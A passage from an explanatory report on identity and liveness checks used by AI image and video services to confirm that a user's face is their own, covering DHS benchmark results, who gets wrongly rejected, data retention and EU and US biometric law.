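The seven participants whose videos were measured would have been enough to find a consistent difference. If the two kinds of picture worked equally well, action pictures would do better for all seven people in only 1 in 128 such experiments.

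The claim is still plausible, because a generator without pictures of someone's teeth or one side of their face has to fill in those parts by guesswork. But the advantage may shrink as generators improve. Agarwal and colleagues plan to adopt personalisation that needs no training for each user, and they cite the same source for it as for Imagine Me. Meta now asks for one photo and makes the other three optional, which suggests that one is enough for a usable likeness. It also tells users that the extra photos improve their images, so more pictures probably still help.

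### What the checks cost honest users

Uploading a photo takes a few seconds, and Meta's single photo takes hardly any longer. A complete CHARCHA test takes 87 seconds. YouTube's selfie video is short, but the creator also has to photograph an ID, and verification can take up to five days.

DHS has compared active and passive checks twice, in the Demonstration and then in the Rally. In the Demonstration, about 660 volunteers tried six active systems, and DHS ran 15 passive systems on samples it had already collected. The active checks took between 22 and 40 seconds on average, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, and between 70% and 92% of users were satisfied with them. The table shows how both kinds did. The Rally's thresholds were maximum error rates.

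| Result | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: genuine users accepted, median system | 85% | 100% |
| Demonstration: genuine users accepted, worst system | 41% | 62% |
| Demonstration: systems that stopped every attack | 2 of 6 | 2 of 15 |
| Rally: systems that met the threshold for genuine users | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| Rally: systems that met the threshold for attacks | 3 of 6 | 1 of 12 |

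In both tests, active checks stopped attacks somewhat more reliably but turned away more genuine users. The Rally's numbers are small, though. If the type of check made no difference, active systems would still do this badly with genuine users about 20% of the time.

The Demonstration also favoured passive systems, because they did not have to handle volunteers who misunderstood an instruction or ran out of time. It left out most of the difficulty a passive service has in getting a usable picture from each user. So the 15-point gap between the median systems probably overstates the difference between the two kinds of check in ordinary use.

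Users don't necessarily dislike active checks. Identy.io's system, which accepted no attacks in the Rally, also had the highest user satisfaction of the six active systems, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

DHS's newer benchmarks also cover deepfake detection. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that the agency plans to name the vendors in the results of its third Rally. Both earlier rounds anonymised them, so buyers had to rely on the vendors that chose to identify themselves, which were naturally the ones that had done well.

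A method that requires an ID can also fail an honest user at several points. DHS recommends document checkers with error rates below 10%. Suppose a service's document checker rejects 10% of genuine IDs, its matcher rejects 1% of genuine pairs and its liveness check rejects 3% of genuine users. If the errors are independent, about 86% of honest users would get through on the first attempt (0.90 × 0.99 × 0.97). The document check would cause most of the failures, so a better liveness check would barely help.

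### Who gets turned away

Age made the clearest difference in the Demonstration. Active systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. A second attempt would help both groups but could widen the relative gap between them. If failures were independent, 0.8% of the younger group and 4% of the older group would fail twice, so older users would be about five times as likely to be locked out.

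Paravision reports that in the Rally, DHS again found that some active systems made more errors with older users. Paravision sells a competing passive system, but its account matches the earlier result. Older users may be slower to read an instruction or less able to turn their heads, or the software may track their faces less well. A longer deadline would help only with slow reading.

The Brno check rejected 11.1% of genuine sessions, and its oldest volunteer was 51. If older users struggle with it as they did with the systems DHS tested, the rejection rate for the public would be higher.

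People who cannot perform an action are worse off than people who are slow, because CHARCHA will usually ask for that action. Imagine Me's three angles would have excluded some people with stiff necks. Meta's single photo is the easiest live method for people who cannot perform these actions, because it requires neither a turn nor an expression. A person with a tremor might manage a head turn but not hold the pose long enough for the software to count it.

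It would be fairest to let users swap an action they can't do for one that is similarly hard to fake, since impostors could claim to need an easier alternative. For account recovery, Meta sends people to manual review or another identity check when its software can't confirm a match or they decline facial recognition. Enrolment could work the same way, though a reviewer at a small startup would have no earlier photos for comparison, and a live face swap might fool them as well.

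Requiring an ID excludes anyone who doesn't have one. Creators can also fail the check if their documents are in a different name from their payments profile, or if their team shares one Google account. People who haven't enrolled can still ask YouTube to remove a fake through its ordinary privacy complaint process, but they have to find the video themselves first.

### Bad light, cheap cameras and skin tone

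Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, measured how much the room and the phone affect passive liveness checks. They collected selfies from 634 paid volunteers on three phones and ran them through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to reject 1% of genuine users.

In office light, seven of the nine systems rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users on every phone. Only one did so in near darkness. Using a statistical model, Howard and colleagues estimated that poor light multiplied a typical system's odds of wrongful rejection by about four. A system that rejected 1.4% of genuine users in office light would reject 5.4% in the dark.

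Some systems did far worse on one phone than on another. In low light, one rejected 66% of genuine users on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22, although it rejected none on either phone in office light. A person who fails a check like that might think something about their face caused the failure, when the cause was the lighting or the phone.

The volunteers also took selfies with an app that guided them without staff. The typical system's rejection rate rose from 1.4% to 2.8%. The lighting was also warmer and came from a different direction, so the app may not have caused the whole increase. Still, people who enrol at home have no technician to position their face, so 2.8% is the better guide to what they will experience.

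Howard and colleagues tested only passive systems, which judged single pictures. A dim room should also hurt an active check that looks for flaws in the image. It may affect landmark detection less, because the software needs to find the corners of the mouth rather than examine the texture of the skin, but the study doesn't show whether this is true.

Skin tone can affect passive checks because many of them examine how skin reflects light. *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) attributes a weakness in older methods to their reliance on small patterns of brightness that look different on darker skin. Later neural networks were more accurate overall but still made more errors for some groups.

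In the Demonstration, DHS found no consistent differences by gender, race or skin tone among the active systems, and only one or two of the 15 passive systems had significant differences for any given group. But LiveBugger found large gaps by sex and race on two Chinese services, so the size of the gaps depends heavily on the vendor. A service can find out how large its own gaps are only by measuring its error rates for each group, which requires collecting demographic data that many users would rather not give.

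### What the services keep

YouTube stores a creator's selfie video, legal name and likeness template for up to three years after their last sign-in. Each sign-in restarts that period, so YouTube keeps an active creator's data until they withdraw consent or delete the account. Turning off the feature also deletes the video, name and template. The information from the ID stays in the creator's payments profile, which they have to delete separately.

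The template comes from the selfie video and the creator's own uploads. YouTube does not use the data to train Google's generative AI models without the creator's consent. Biometric Update cites media reports that Google's general privacy policy is broad enough to allow such training, so the creator has to trust YouTube's narrower promise.

Meta deletes the embeddings within seconds of creating them but keeps the setup photos until the user switches the feature off. Under the 2024 disclosures, Meta may use the photos and prompts to evaluate how well its technology works. CHARCHA's trained add-on is arguably more sensitive than the embeddings or the photos, since anyone who obtained a copy could make new images of the user.

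Pictures stolen from CHARCHA would reveal users' faces, but data stolen from an ID-based service could also reveal their legal names and document details. A video generator that added an ID check to stop impostors would expose every honest user to that added risk.

### What biometric law requires

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies. For a consumer app, the relevant exception is usually explicit consent. Under Article 7, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. A company may not keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires.

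Article 9 covers face matching more clearly than action checks. Software that measures whether a mouth is open does not identify anybody, so CHARCHA's scoring may fall outside the article. The pictures and the trained add-on are still personal data, so the service needs a legal basis to hold them.

YouTube's method raises a harder question, because it scans the faces of everyone in a new video to find the few who have enrolled. It relies on consent for enrolled creators and on its legitimate interests for the other scans, but legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions in Article 9. Guidelines 3/2019 of the European Data Protection Board, on video devices, conclude that a hotel that scans its guests to spot VIPs who have agreed to it needs the other guests' consent too. YouTube's defence is that its system discards scans that match nobody and cannot identify anyone who hasn't enrolled,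 but the hotel could have made much the same argument.

In the United States, the rules vary by state. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to explain in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and to get a written release before it scans the geometry of a face. The company must destroy the data when it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with it, whichever comes first. YouTube's limit matches the three-year deadline. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Texas also requires notice and consent, but only its attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

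Meta asks users to waive any claim under both laws, in the 2024 disclosures and again in the verification terms for added photos. The terms cover what happens if a court finds part of the waiver invalid. The waiver has little effect in Texas, because users could not have sued under that state's law.

The waiver covers only people who accepted the terms. If someone uploads a stranger's photo and Meta scans the face to compare it with the setup photo, the stranger, who has agreed to nothing, could argue that Meta needed a release. Meta could reply that the Illinois law does not cover an embedding that lasts a few seconds and cannot identify anyone. A service that enrolled a face swap would be open to a similar claim from the person whose face it stored, and its defence would be weaker if it kept a template for years.
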